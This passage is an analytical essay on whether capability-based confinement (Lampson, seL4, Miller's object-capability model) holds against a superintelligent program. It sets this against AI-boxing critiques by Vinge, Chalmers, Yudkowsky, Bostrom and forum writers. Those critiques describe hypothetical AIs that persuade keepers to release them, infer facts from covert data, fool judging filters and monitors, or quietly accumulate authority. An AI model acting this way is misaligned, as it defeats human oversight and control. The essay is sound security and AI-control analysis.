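# Whether Confinement by Capabilities Holds However Intelligent the Confined Program Is

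## Confinement, capabilities and authority

In computer security, confinement means running a program so that it can affect, or pass information to, only what its user has allowed. It is useful to anyone who runs software they did not write and cannot fully check. One family of designs, object-capability systems, confines programs by using capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object (a file, a printer, another program) and gives the right to use it. Programs in these systems act on each other only through capabilities, and they gain new ones only through those they already hold.

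Designers of capability systems hold that a confined program can do only what its authority allows, however clever it is. Critics concerned with highly capable AI reply that such a program could get authority through the people and programs that hold it, or through flaws in the system that confines it. Both sides use terms that were developed to discuss compilers, calculators and billing files, so it helps to define them first.

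### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gave the problem its name. It describes a program, the customer, that calls a program belonging to someone else, the service. The service might calculate a tax bill from the customer's accounts. Lampson took it as more or less settled that an operating system could stop the service from reading or changing data it wasn't authorized to use. He worried that the service could leak data the customer gave it on purpose, for example by passing the accounts to the service's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a miscalculation leaves wrong answers as evidence.

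Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", meaning that no program, once confined, could leak. He did not promise that every program would still work under confinement, and one that misbehaves may well run into a trap and stop. The program's surroundings must therefore prevent leaks, and the aim is the same whatever the program is for, whoever wrote it and however good it is at what it does.

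He then listed the ways he could think of for the data to get out. The service can keep the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also encode information in the amount of its bill, since the owner must receive a copy. A strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. A system that forbids one program to write a file while another is reading it provides an unintended signal, because an outsider can tell whether the file is in use. The service can also vary how much it computes, which changes the speed of the whole machine, and other programs can observe the change. That signal is noisy and perhaps very slow, but suitable coding gets a message through unless the effect on the machine is exactly zero.

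Lampson sorted these into three kinds of channel. Storage channels run through anything that the supervisor (the core of the operating system, now usually called the kernel) maintains and that the service can write and an outsider can read. Files are one example, and he also counted the file-in-use signal. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information to the owner, but the service can add extra information to them. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, and his example is the load on the system.

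Against all this he set a handful of rules. He took for granted that the confined program keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next. Given that, one rule is enough by itself:

- **Total isolation.** The confined program makes no calls on any other program.

Unfortunately almost nothing useful can run that way. Reading input, or merely taking turns on the processor, already involves the supervisor. So Lampson relaxed the rule:

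- **Transitivity.** If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined as well.

The supervisor cannot itself be confined, which means the customer has to trust it, and the supervisor has to deserve that by closing every channel that runs through it. For storage he thought fairly ordinary techniques would do, once somebody had found all the storage. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed a further principle:

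- **Masking.** The caller determines everything that the confined program puts into those channels.

The customer can reasonably be allowed to set the bill because the service can refuse the job, and Lampson pointed out that industrial purchase orders work exactly this way. For covert channels, the supervisor has to enforce the customer's specification, which may mean slowing the program down or generating needless disk traffic. A customer who finds this overhead too high can settle for a limit on how fast the channels leak.

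Lampson acknowledged a weakness in the argument. The supervisor's builders must list every channel before they can block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous way of finding them all existed for a system of even moderate complexity. In his note he treated his own examples as a complete list, so the guarantee about arbitrary programs depended on his having thought of every leak.

### Capabilities and access lists

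Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT had introduced the word "capability" a few years earlier, in a 1966 design for a supervisor that would let many users share one machine. According to the historical chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, every process (roughly, a running program) in their design has a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry names one object and specifies what the process may do with it, such as read, read and write, or execute a stretch of memory. The process uses an object by giving the position of the object's entry in the list, so it cannot reach anything that is not listed.

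This works only if programs cannot write their own entries. On the first machine to use the scheme, a small time-sharing computer at MIT, the C-list sat in a part of memory that only the operating system could read or change. A design at the University of Chicago kept capabilities and ordinary data in separate registers and separate segments of memory, because a program that could edit a capability as if it were a number could forge any capability.

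Two features of the 1966 design bear directly on confinement. First, a process could create a subordinate process with an empty C-list, copy in whichever of its own capabilities the job required, and take them away again. Dennis and Van Horn intended this partly for debugging, since a faulty new procedure could not damage files it had no capability for. Second, a protected procedure ran with its creator's capabilities rather than its caller's. The caller could use the service without getting capabilities for the objects behind it, and the procedure could access only those of the caller's objects that the caller passed in.

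A protected procedure is an early example of a deputy, a program or person that holds authority and uses it at another's request. The word comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler that could write to a system directory on the operator's behalf and to a user's files on the user's behalf. The compiler overwrote the billing records because a user had given it the name of the file that held them.

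Most operating systems instead attach to each file an access list of who may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains the contrast with a table that has a row for every subject (whoever or whatever seeks access) and a column for every resource. An access list is a column of that table, and a C-list is a row. In this table, the two look like the same information arranged in two ways, and many people have concluded that they are equivalent.

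Miller and colleagues disagree, because a static table leaves out how programs refer to things and how rights change over time. With access lists, a program asks for a file by a name that any program can use, and the system separately checks whether the asker may have it. A capability both identifies the file and grants the right to use it. Access lists also have to name their subjects, and the lists are hard to keep current if subjects appear and disappear every second. In practice, the subjects are therefore user accounts, so every program a person starts gets that person's rights, whatever its task.

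The result is ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has because of whose account it runs under, without anyone having granted them for the task. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of a solitaire game, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game. On the ordinary systems of the day, it could also search the player's email and sell what it found without breaking any security rule.

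### Two ways to copy a file

The same paper has a neater example, in the form of two Unix commands that do the same thing. The first is

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

Here the shell (the program that reads what the user types) passes `cp` two pieces of text. They are only names. To turn them into files, `cp` has to open them itself, and since the user might have typed any names at all, `cp` must be able to open any file that the user can. A cautious administrator who wanted to trim its rights to the minimum would find nothing to trim. The second command is

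`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

This time the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` as file descriptors, which are Unix's references to open files, so `cat` doesn't need their names. On an ordinary Unix machine `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them. If the system took those rights away, `cat` would still work but `cp` would not.

If an enemy had written both programs, the hostile `cp` could read, alter or erase everything the user owns. The hostile `cat` could spoil the copy, but it would have access only to its two open files, however ingenious it was. Miller and Shapiro conclude that ordinary systems already contain both styles of access control, and that object-capability systems differ mainly in dropping the style `cp` uses. File descriptors are not quite capabilities, though. Miller and colleagues note that an access list governs the socket through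 which one process passes a descriptor to another, so how far descriptors can spread depends on that list.

### Permission and authority

So far "rights" has meant both permission and authority. A permission is a program's direct right to use an object. Authority is all the effects that a program can bring about, directly or through others that act for it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the Unix password file. One program has permission to read the file and sends copies of the text to a second program, which has no such permission. The second program therefore has authority to read the file, and an auditor who looked only at permissions would miss this.

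Anyone who wants to confine a program needs to know what authority it has. This is harder to work out than who holds which capabilities, because it also depends on what other programs do. An arrangement-only bound considers only who holds which capabilities and assumes that every program is hostile. It can reliably show that a program cannot gain a given authority, but otherwise it shows only that the program might. A behavioural bound is tighter because it also relies on certain programs or people behaving as expected.

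A small forwarding program shows the difference between reasoning only from how capabilities are arranged and reasoning also from how programs behave. An owner who wants to lend out an object and be able to take it back gives the borrower a capability to a forwarder, which passes messages to the object until the owner switches it off. Someone who knows only the arrangement must allow that the forwarder might give the borrower direct access to the object, which the borrower would keep after the forwarder was switched off. Anyone who has read the forwarder's few lines of code can rule that out. Miller and Shapiro recommend reasoning from the arrangement alone for possible adversaries, and from behaviour for programs that there is reason to think one understands.

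Both kinds of bound depend on a trusted base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. On the MIT machine, the operating system that protected the C-lists belonged to the trusted base and the users' programs did not. A bug in the operating system could leave every C-list unenforced, whereas a bug in a user's program could ruin that user's results.

### When a guarantee depends on intelligence

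A guarantee is intelligence-independent if somebody has proved it for all programs that could be run and none of its premises fails when the program becomes more intelligent. The second condition is needed because a proof can cover every program and still depend on an assumption about what programs can work out.

The operating-system kernel seL4 has a guarantee that holds however intelligent the confined program is. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved, with a computer checking each step, that a component can change only those parts of the system that a stated policy lets it change. Their running example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks at a time. The component that routes the traffic is an entire copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that would be impractical to verify. The theorem limits what this component can do "without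 the need to consult the code". Its premises concern the kernel and the policy, such as the requirement that the policy not give the component complete control over another component. None concerns what the component can figure out, so the same limit would apply if Linux were replaced with a far more capable program.

The guarantee covers what a component can change but not what it can learn, so it does not solve Lampson's problem. It also does not cover the device's router manager, a small component that sets up the connections and has access to all the networks. Sewell and colleagues say somebody has to verify the router manager's behaviour separately.

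A guarantee can fail if it depends on what the confined program doesn't know. Suppose the program has access to a locked archive, and is assumed to be unable to read the contents because nobody has told it the password. A password is data, and Miller and Shapiro observe that access to data is limited by knowledge rather than by permission, so a program that can work out which number it needs, "whether 3 or your private key", can have it. If the password is the name of the owner's dog, a program that is good enough at guessing can read the archive. A long random key is a less clear-cut case, because the guarantee then depends on how much computation anybody can do, and intelligence helps only if it finds a faster method than trying the keys one by one.

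The test does not cover whether the premises are true. If the kernel proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, and the processor does not, the assumption is false however intelligent the confined program is. A more intelligent program is just more likely to find the fault and use it. Similarly, no program's intelligence can add a channel to the machine, but a more intelligent program is more likely to find one that Lampson left off his list.

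## The claim that authority sets the limit, whatever the program's intelligence

The seL4 proof covers one kernel. Designers of object-capability systems make a broader claim about any system that follows certain rules. They derive this claim from a small model of how programs interact.

Miller and Shapiro's model contains only objects and references. An object, such as a running program, combines code with state, which is the collection of references it holds. An object that holds a reference to another object can send it messages, and a message can carry copies of the sender's own references. Objects have no other way to affect each other. The model represents the world outside the computer through devices, such as a screen or a network card. A program can affect that world only by sending a message to a device, or by getting another program to send one.

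Most of this is ordinary object-oriented programming, but the capability version adds some prohibitions. No program may turn a number into a reference, look inside another object's private state, or share a changeable variable with programs it has no reference to. C++ breaks the first rule by letting programmers turn any integer into a pointer, and Java breaks the third because its static variables let objects interact without references. These prohibitions matter because a program's safety depends on what the system stops other programs from doing, while its ability to work depends only on what the system lets it do.

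### How a program gets a reference

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, the doctoral thesis that develops the model further, goes through every way in which a program B can come to hold a reference to an object C:

- By initial conditions: B already holds the reference when the analysis starts.
- By parenthood: B creates C, and at that moment B holds the only reference to it.
- By endowment: another program, A, already holds a reference to C. A creates B and puts a copy of the reference into B's starting state.
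- By introduction: B and C both exist, and A holds references to both. A sends B a message that contains its reference to C.

B's intelligence does not add to this list of ways to get a reference. Initial conditions and endowment are settled before B's code runs. Under parenthood, B can create as many objects as it likes, but each starts with at most the references B already held, so B gains no new access to anything outside. B's abilities might matter only in introduction, because B may be able to send A a message asking for the reference. Even then, A's code determines whether A grants the request, and A can pass on only what it holds.

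Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no reference joins two groups of objects, the groups stay separate permanently, because no object can introduce them to each other. If a few objects bridge the groups, Miller adds, any further connection depends on what those objects do.

Not every capability system has had the rule that A must already have a reference to B. Cal-TSS, an early time-sharing system, lacked it. Miller argues that capabilities could not solve Lampson's confinement problem in such a system. The reason is that an accomplice outside the box could send a capability in.

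### The calculator in the box

To show how the model confines a program, Miller and Shapiro start with a pocket calculator from before wireless. A customer who distrusts the manufacturer might worry that the sums are wrong, but she can safely enter her accounts because she can see that no wire leaves the case.

In the software version, capabilities take the place of wires. Max has written a calculator program, and Cassie wants to run it on her accounts without anything getting back to Max.

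1. Max and Cassie both have access to a factory maker, a program a few lines long that Cassie trusts to behave as its code specifies.
2. Max gives the factory maker his calculator code as plain text. The factory maker returns a factory with the text inside, and marks it with a stamp that no other program can apply.
3. Max sends Cassie the factory. Her program accepts it only if it carries the stamp, so Max cannot substitute a look-alike that he wrote himself.
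4. Cassie knows from the factory maker's code that a factory stores only text. Text is data and not a capability, so the factory has no connection to Max or to anything else.
5. Cassie tells the factory to make a calculator, and supplies the references that it should start with. The loader, the part of the system that starts new programs, combines Max's code with Cassie's references and returns the only reference to the new calculator.

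The running calculator therefore starts with only the references Cassie gave it. It can create objects of its own, but they will be confined too. Only Cassie can reach it, so only she can introduce it to anything else. If she makes a second calculator from the same factory, the two cannot communicate unless she connects them. Cassie hasn't read Max's code, and the argument doesn't depend on what the code does or how well it does it.

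The argument depends on Cassie starting the program herself. If Max offered her a calculator that was already running, say on his website, she could not tell what references it held. Miller and Shapiro do not claim to confine a program like that.

Confinement also depends on the loader, which must give a new program the references its creator listed and nothing more. Miller calls this requirement loader isolation. Many programming languages fail it because they have what he calls magic names, words that any code can use to reach some source of authority whether or not its creator meant to grant it. In Java, for instance, whoever loads a program cannot override certain system classes, and some of those classes carry authority. Cassie could supply an empty list of references and still start a program able to do harm. Even E, the capability language Miller created, has a few magic names. He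 thinks they are mostly harmless because their values give no authority, but says someone should fix this.

### Bounds that trust nobody and bounds that trust a few programs

Miller arranges a program's actual authority and the two kinds of bound on it as nested sets:

actual authority ⊆ behavioural bound ⊆ arrangement-only bound

Nobody can calculate actual authority in general, but the two larger sets are easier to calculate. An effect missing from either set is also missing from actual authority, so either set can safely be used to rule it out. The arrangement-only bound is the larger of the two, so it includes more effects that are outside actual authority.

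The arrangement-only bound assumes that every program will pass on whatever it holds, so it depends only on whether a chain of references, followed in either direction, connects the confined program to the object that needs protection. Without such a chain, the program will never reach the object. Holders of the view think the bound does not depend on intelligence, because making a program more intelligent does not add a reference to the diagram. Within the model they are right, since the result covers every program and has no premise about what a program can work out.

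However, the bound is very loose. Cassie needs a reference to her calculator to use it, and she also holds references to her files. Under a strict arrangement-only analysis, the calculator may therefore end up with the files, because Cassie might hand them over. She can conclude that it gets only what she gave it at the start only if she relies on her own program, and on herself, not to give it more later. So even in this simple case, the useful guarantee is a behavioural bound that depends on the people and programs between the confined program and everything else.

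Redell described in 1974 a forwarder that its owner can switch off, which capability programmers call the caretaker. It shows what can be gained by trusting a program. Suppose Cassie wants to lend her calendar to a scheduling program for a week. A direct reference would give the scheduler permanent full access, because references in the model have no conditions or expiry dates. Instead, she runs a short function that creates a forwarder and a switch, which share one variable. Each time a message arrives, the forwarder checks the variable and either sends the message to the calendar unchanged or returns an error. Cassie gives the scheduler the forwarder and turns the switch off at the end of the week.

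The scheduler never had permission to use the calendar, and it still has permission to use the forwarder, so someone who looked only at permissions would think that nothing had happened. According to Miller, this is how some researchers came to believe that capability systems cannot revoke access.

Cassie is also relying on the calendar's code not to return a direct reference to the calendar, which would give the scheduler access that the switch does not control. For objects that the owner cannot rely on, Miller recommends a membrane, which wraps each reference that crosses it in either direction in a separate forwarder. A single switch controls all the forwarders. Plain data passes through unwrapped, because nobody can revoke what the recipient has already learned.

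Miller and Shapiro use the same kind of reasoning against W. E. Boebert, who had argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability machine could not stop programs with top-secret clearance from passing information to programs with lower clearance. In their reply, Cassie connects two untrusted programs through a variable that holds a whole number. One program gets an object that can only set the variable, and the other gets an object that can only read it. Boebert's attack begins by sending a capability through the connection, and an analysis that considers only how the objects are arranged has to treat that as possible. The code, however, shows that the connection carries whole numbers in one direction and never carries capabilities.

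The caretaker's forwarder checks its switch and never examines the message, and the one-way connection checks only that it has received a whole number. Both treat an ingenious message the same as a stupid one, so these behavioural bounds also hold however intelligent the program is, as long as the code has been understood correctly. Proofs can help establish that it has. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) verified patterns of this kind in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, with a computer checking every step. One of their examples of a property worth protecting is that a stored number always stays even.

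Suppose Cassie instead used a forwarder that passed on any message it classified as harmless. Her bound would hold only until a message fooled the classifier, and a more intelligent program is better at composing such a message. So a behavioural bound holds regardless of the confined program's intelligence only if somebody has established how the trusted program responds to every message it could receive, not just the ones people thought to test.

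### Applying the claim to AI

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, apply the claim to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks. They want many AIs to serve many different people and hold each other in check, much as institutions do under a constitution, and they oppose trying to make the world safe by giving one dominant AI the right goals. Having AIs check each other requires secure computers. Even if the first AGI sits in an impenetrable box, they argue, the knowledge of how to build one will spread and somebody will release one. After that, the security of the systems it meets limits what it can do. In their argument, capabilities therefore serve mainly to protect everybody else's systems rather than to box in a single AI.

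They claim that, to the degree that systems are formally secure, "that security is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". They conclude that engineers could reach the necessary standard well before anyone builds AGI. The condition of formal security limits the claim about intelligence to properties that somebody has proved.

Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful. They list six techniques for keeping an agent's decisions in line with the wishes of whoever gives it a task, including giving it only the authority it needs, rewarding cooperation and monitoring effects. They describe the combined approach as independent of the agent's intelligence. The model supports this for least authority but not for rewards and monitoring, since an intelligent agent might find a way to collect the reward without cooperating, or to do harm that the monitor misses.

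Capability designers who write about AI often contrast digital boundaries with physical ones. Enough force will break any wall, but they argue that a digital boundary can be perfect because no sequence of instructions amounts to greater force. They add that perfect boundaries are easy to provide, since every modern processor can keep one program out of another's memory. The contrast holds for the boundary as specified, but the processor that enforces it is a physical object and may not match its specification.

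Good boundaries may be easy to build, but much software is still insecure. Their explanation is that programs are useful because they cooperate, so people make holes in the boundaries, and ambient authority makes the holes much too big. Duettmann's *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* compares this to giving a delivery company access to the house when it only needs the parcel. A company given only the parcel can still lose or damage it, but it can't steal the furniture.

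None of these designers claims that anyone can be certain a system is perfect. Even if a mathematical proof is perfect, the person checking it can make a mistake, the checking software can have a bug, and everyone can misunderstand what the theorem means. The designers therefore want different kinds of evidence, and Peterson and colleagues point out that seL4 has a proof and has also withstood a full-scale test attack. They also acknowledge that the proof assumes the hardware is sound, though a manufacturer may have built in a secret trap door. They propose laying out an open processor design at random on reprogrammable chips, so that no one could plant a flaw that worked in most copies. They estimate that this would slow computing by at least a factor of ten, in an industry where an extra cost of 3% is enough to make widespread adoption very unlikely.

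Some capability designers have begun to apply these ideas to agents built on language models. Endo, a software project that draws on Miller's work, has a demonstration prototype called Endo Familiar in which capabilities control what an AI agent can do. The reasoning is that if a customer-service chatbot has no capability for adding email addresses to an account, nobody can talk it into adding one, even if it is bad at detecting fraud.

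A mailing-list discussion in February and March 2026 raised a harder case. Karp (2026), in *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety*, proposed a proxy that would carry all communication between an agent and everything else. The proxy would hold the secret keys the agent needs to authenticate itself and sign only requests that satisfied the user's policy. It would also withhold data that the user wanted to keep private.

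Jasvir Nagra objected that a system has already failed if it has to decide whether a message is acceptable just by looking at it. He compared this with the filters websites use to screen requests, which block harmless text while attackers find new ways to disguise dangerous text. In a capability system, he said, safety comes from what someone granted, not from a late attempt to infer intent. Ben Laurie asked how the proxy would recognize private data. Karp replied that companies mark documents as confidential, and Laurie said he was worried about information the agent had extracted from such a document.

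Karp responded by separating permissions from data. For permissions, the proxy is a caretaker, because all the agent's capabilities go through it. Filtering data is harder once the agent has the data. Karp thought the proxy could do a reasonable job, but saw no hope if agents talked to each other directly. Controlling permissions takes only a forwarder with a switch, which can work equally well against any agent, but looking for leaked information takes a forwarder that judges, which has to outwit the agent it is watching.

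### The claim and its conditions

Stated so that it can be tested, the claim is as follows. Take any program, however intelligent, that a loader starts with a given list of references. Everything it can ever bring about lies within the arrangement-only bound for that list and, where trusted programs stand in between, within the tighter behavioural bound. This is true provided that:

- The trusted base, including the processor, enforces the rules of the model.
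- The loader gives the program the listed references and no others.
- Every trusted program behaves as the analysis assumes, whatever message it receives. Miller and Shapiro treat a human user as one more participant in the system, so this condition also applies to people who read the program's output and act on it. Peterson and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out an AI persuading its handlers to release it, though they find such gullibility implausible.
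- The effects in question travel by messages. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of the model on purpose.
- The authority in question comes from holding references and not from knowing something, such as a password.

To refute the claim, a critic would need to show a program that exceeded its bound while all these conditions held. A critic can also accept the claim but argue that a sufficiently intelligent program would make one of the conditions false, or find one that was already false.

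## The objection that a cleverer mind will get out

Critics of confinement mostly write about superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. They worry mainly about the person who reads the confined program's output, and they seldom mention kernels, loaders or forwarders.

### A prisoner who gives good advice

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could restrict superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, as the prisoner experiences them, he said the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring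 freedom.

At that ratio, ten years of planning take about five minutes of the masters' time. The masters free the prisoner themselves by acting on its advice, which is what they set up the data link to get. The prisoner needs only a faster mind than theirs, not a better kind. Vinge doubts that speed is always enough, since a dog's mind might run for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. So extra time helps the prisoner only if some piece of advice would free it and its kind of mind could think of that advice.

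Drexler's other option was to build the rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Competition also encourages owners to loosen a machine's confinement, because they get more work out of it if they widen the data link or stop checking its advice.

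### Leakproof and useless

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter form of confinement in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he wanted developers to create AI inside simulated worlds, give it no way out and no input from outside, and go slowly. People could watch the simulated minds, but those minds must not be able to tell how people reacted, or they could learn to manipulate the watchers.

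When he worked the idea out in print the next year, he concluded that nobody could fully achieve it. His argument closes off one refuge after another:

- A system that has no effect on people is of no use to them. At the least they must observe it, and then information has already leaked out. A truly leakproof system is therefore impossible, "or at least pointless".
- The people watching will have some way to release the system, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on releasing it.
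- If the system can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure outside. With a good enough understanding of psychology, it can work out which messages will get it released.
- Forbidding conversation doesn't help if the system has read human texts. It can model its observers from those and behave in whatever way will lead them to let it out.
- Withholding the texts doesn't quite help either. People designed the simulated world, and its quirks are clues to its designers.

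Chalmers was describing a mind as far beyond the cleverest humans as they are beyond a mouse. For earlier and weaker systems he recommended virtual worlds, which he thought almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body. He therefore expected this protection to weaken as the confined program became more intelligent, whereas capability designers say theirs does not.

In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers noted that Lampson's confinement problem was a precursor to the leakproof idea. He also doubted that people should keep an AI confined forever if they had reason to think it benign. He thought somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI anyway, and he preferred that the first one be benign.

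In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, challenges the hope that a mind given very little information would stay harmless. People in a world with an average IQ of 140 see the stars change in brightness and record every change. The changes are a message from an alien civilization, and its bits arrive slowly. The humans stand for the confined AI and the aliens for its keepers. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible, and that a large enough team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. The story illustrates how a little data may reveal a lot, but as fiction it can't establish how much a real machine would learn from a given amount.

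Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as one method among several. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists boxing under "capability control", where "capability" means ability, not an unforgeable reference. That heading also includes rewarding cooperation, limiting what the AI knows or can do, and setting tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom contrasts these methods with "motivation selection", which means shaping what the AI wants. The guide notes that an AI must interact with the world to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Its writer adds that boxes and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained one, but concedes that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable position.

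### The argument in five premises

Put together, these arguments come to something like this:

1. A box is useful only if something comes out of it.
2. Someone or something outside reads what comes out.
3. That reader holds authority that the confined program lacks.
4. A sufficiently capable mind can find an output that leads the reader to use that authority as the mind wishes.
5. Designers cannot list every such output, or every other way out, in advance.

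If all five are true, designers who rely on blocking the routes they know about cannot be sure of holding a sufficiently capable mind.

The premises about output and readers need no analogy. Lampson came close to conceding them when he gave up total isolation because almost nothing useful could run under it. Whether the reader holds authority depends on the installation, and designers have some control over it. They could, for instance, send the output to a small program that checks a mathematical proof, reports whether it is valid and has no power over anything else. That would limit what reaches people, but a person would still have to read the report eventually, and that person could take action and contact others.

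The argument depends mostly on premise 4, whose support comes mainly from analogies with prisoners, aliens and mice. There is some evidence about persuasion, since people talk each other into bad decisions every day, and Chalmers cites role-plays in which one person pretends to be a boxed AI and asks another for release. But the premise combines two claims, that a suitable output exists and that a capable mind can find it, and intelligence helps only with the second. No message will make the caretaker's forwarder hand over a direct reference to the calendar, so the scheduler can't find one, however intelligent it is.

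Nobody can check whether such an output exists for a human reader. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters, even using only 26 letters and a space, and that number has more than 1,400 digits. If the program may answer only yes or no, the reader can decide beforehand what to do in either case, and the program can then influence only which of the two happens. It may still choose the worse one, and a reader who asks many questions gives it many such choices. Premise 4 is therefore very plausible for a person who reads free text and acts on it, but it becomes less plausible as the output is more restricted and the reader's responses are more fixed.

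Lampson's own doubts about finding every channel support the premise that nobody can list every route out. However, the premise weakens only defences that depend on such a list. The seL4 proof covers anything a component might do, within the proof's description of the kernel, so it needs no list of attacks. The premise still applies to that description, which may omit a fact about the machine, and to the human reader, about whom nobody has proved anything.

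### What the critics deny

Critics often treat three different objections as one: that the confinement has flaws, that the person reading the program's output can be influenced, and that the designers' model of the world is incomplete. Each contradicts a different part of the object-capability claim.

A critic who says that the box has flaws is claiming that the trusted base fails to enforce the rules, or that the loader hands over references that aren't listed. If the critic is right, the connectivity theorem is still true of systems that follow the rules, but it doesn't apply to this machine. Intelligence matters here because a better programmer finds more bugs, but a flawless box would fully answer this objection.

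Vinge's prisoner doesn't need a flaw in the box to escape, because its masters can open the door. His argument denies that trusted participants behave as the analysis assumes, so it threatens the behavioural bound. It is consistent with the arrangement-only bound, which assumes that every participant may pass on whatever it holds. Under that bound, anything the masters can do, including opening the door, already counts as something the prisoner might bring about. A strict capability analysis would therefore have warned the masters. Cassie faced the same difficulty with her calculator. The dispute is over whether anyone may assume that the masters will keep the door shut and derive a tighter bound from that assumption.

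The third objection is that not all the relevant effects travel by messages and not all authority comes from holding references. Miller and Shapiro concede part of this, on covert channels and passwords. Chalmers's point about design quirks and Yudkowsky's story are also relevant, because both concern what a mind can infer from data that nobody meant to be informative. The model doesn't limit what a program can infer, so drawing an inference doesn't take a program beyond its bound. For the same reason, the model doesn't support a safety plan that depends on the program's ignorance. The limit on effects that do travel by messages still holds.

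### The two traditions meet

A 2009 discussion on LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI, briefly brought the two traditions together. One participant suggested that the defences people use against computer worms, such as isolated networks, varied machines and limits on traffic, might be a cheap way to lower the risk from superintelligence. Another, who had gone into cryptography partly because of that risk, thought these defences were expensive and of little use. This participant argued that companies and governments already had strong reasons to protect their networks and spent billions of dollars doing so, yet attackers who weren't necessarily professionals kept getting in.

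A third participant asked the cryptographer about object capabilities and the removal of ambient authority. The cryptographer remembered reading about Miller's language E and thinking it a good idea, but didn't know why so few people had adopted it. The reason might be inertia, or drawbacks that its proponents didn't publicize. The cryptographer doubted that any security measure could lower the risk substantially without a huge cost, and thought that somebody should study the costs and benefits if there was enough money, but that this was a low priority.

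The participant who had asked blamed partly inertia and partly users having to understand more to use capability systems, though better interfaces might reduce that burden. Someone else said that Miller and others were working in this style at Google. In a separate exchange about Microsoft and open-source systems, a commenter said they knew of no active project that applied capabilities to a whole operating system.

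None of this challenged the claim that a capability boundary would hold. The break-ins happened on networks that mostly didn't use capabilities, so they are evidence about what people install, not about whether the design works. What people install is still a serious problem for Peterson and colleagues, who want secure systems everywhere to limit whatever AI somebody eventually releases.

A different participant saw no benefit at all, arguing that even in a perfect world an AI could do valuable work, earn money online and buy more computing power. It could do this without breaching any boundary, because every customer and seller would have agreed to the trade. The AI would be using authority that people had given it, and they might not notice how much it had accumulated. The first participant suggested safeguards under which software could spread mainly by providing value to people. The critic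 answered that safeguards constrain behaviour but not values, and that an AI powerful enough to ignore people would go back to whatever it preferred.

The argument resumed in 2012, when *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* quoted Nick Szabo, who is known for his ideas about digital money. Szabo thought the only useful questions about AI came from computer security. He argued that if security against malicious software could become as strong as symmetric-key cryptography, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message, then "it doesn't matter how smart the software is". His comparison depends on one-way functions existing, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

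The post's writer, who had built a widely used cryptography library, thought that defenders were losing everywhere except in cryptography. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs whose purpose is security, had contained flaws that made the machines running them vulnerable. These flaws are better evidence for that view than break-ins on ordinary networks, because their developers were trying hard to make the programs secure.

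The writer's other reason is that output can subvert whoever receives it. Suppose a hostile AI sends a man in an impregnable fortress a philosophical argument that is wrong but completely convincing, and he abandons his goals for the AI's. Or suppose it subverts his robot servant, which still believes it works for him. The fortress is intact in both cases. The writer asks how anyone could say that the man or the robot had been subverted without referring to their goals, and concludes that fully solving security is not very different from giving an AI the right goals.

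This goes too far as an objection to bounds. Without knowing the robot's purpose, we can still work out the most it could do with the references it holds. We do need to know its purpose to say whether it misused them. Capability designers accept this whenever they call a deputy confused, because a confused deputy uses its authority against the purpose for which that authority was granted. Szabo replied that people could usefully study a computer's "goals" only in actual algorithms. He suggested postconditions, statements that must be true when a program finishes, and imagined software that ignored the output of any program that had violated one. That would work for conditions somebody can write down and check, but the soundness of a philosophical argument is not such a condition.

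### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

- What anyone can prove. Both sides can accept that a proof may cover every possible program. They differ over how much of what matters falls inside such a proof, since its subject is a model and nobody has a comparable model of a human reader.
- Whether the box matches the proof. Capability designers expect careful engineering and varied evidence to close most of the gap, while critics expect a superintelligence to find whatever gap remains.
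- What leaks. The model counts messages, but Chalmers counts everything an observer can see and everything the confined mind can infer about the observer.
- Who will act for the program. A tight bound needs participants whose response to every message somebody understands, and critics doubt that people can ever be such participants.
- What people really granted. Permission to give advice, or to trade, may carry far more authority than the list of references suggests.

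## Early proposals for confining superintelligent AI and what they assumed

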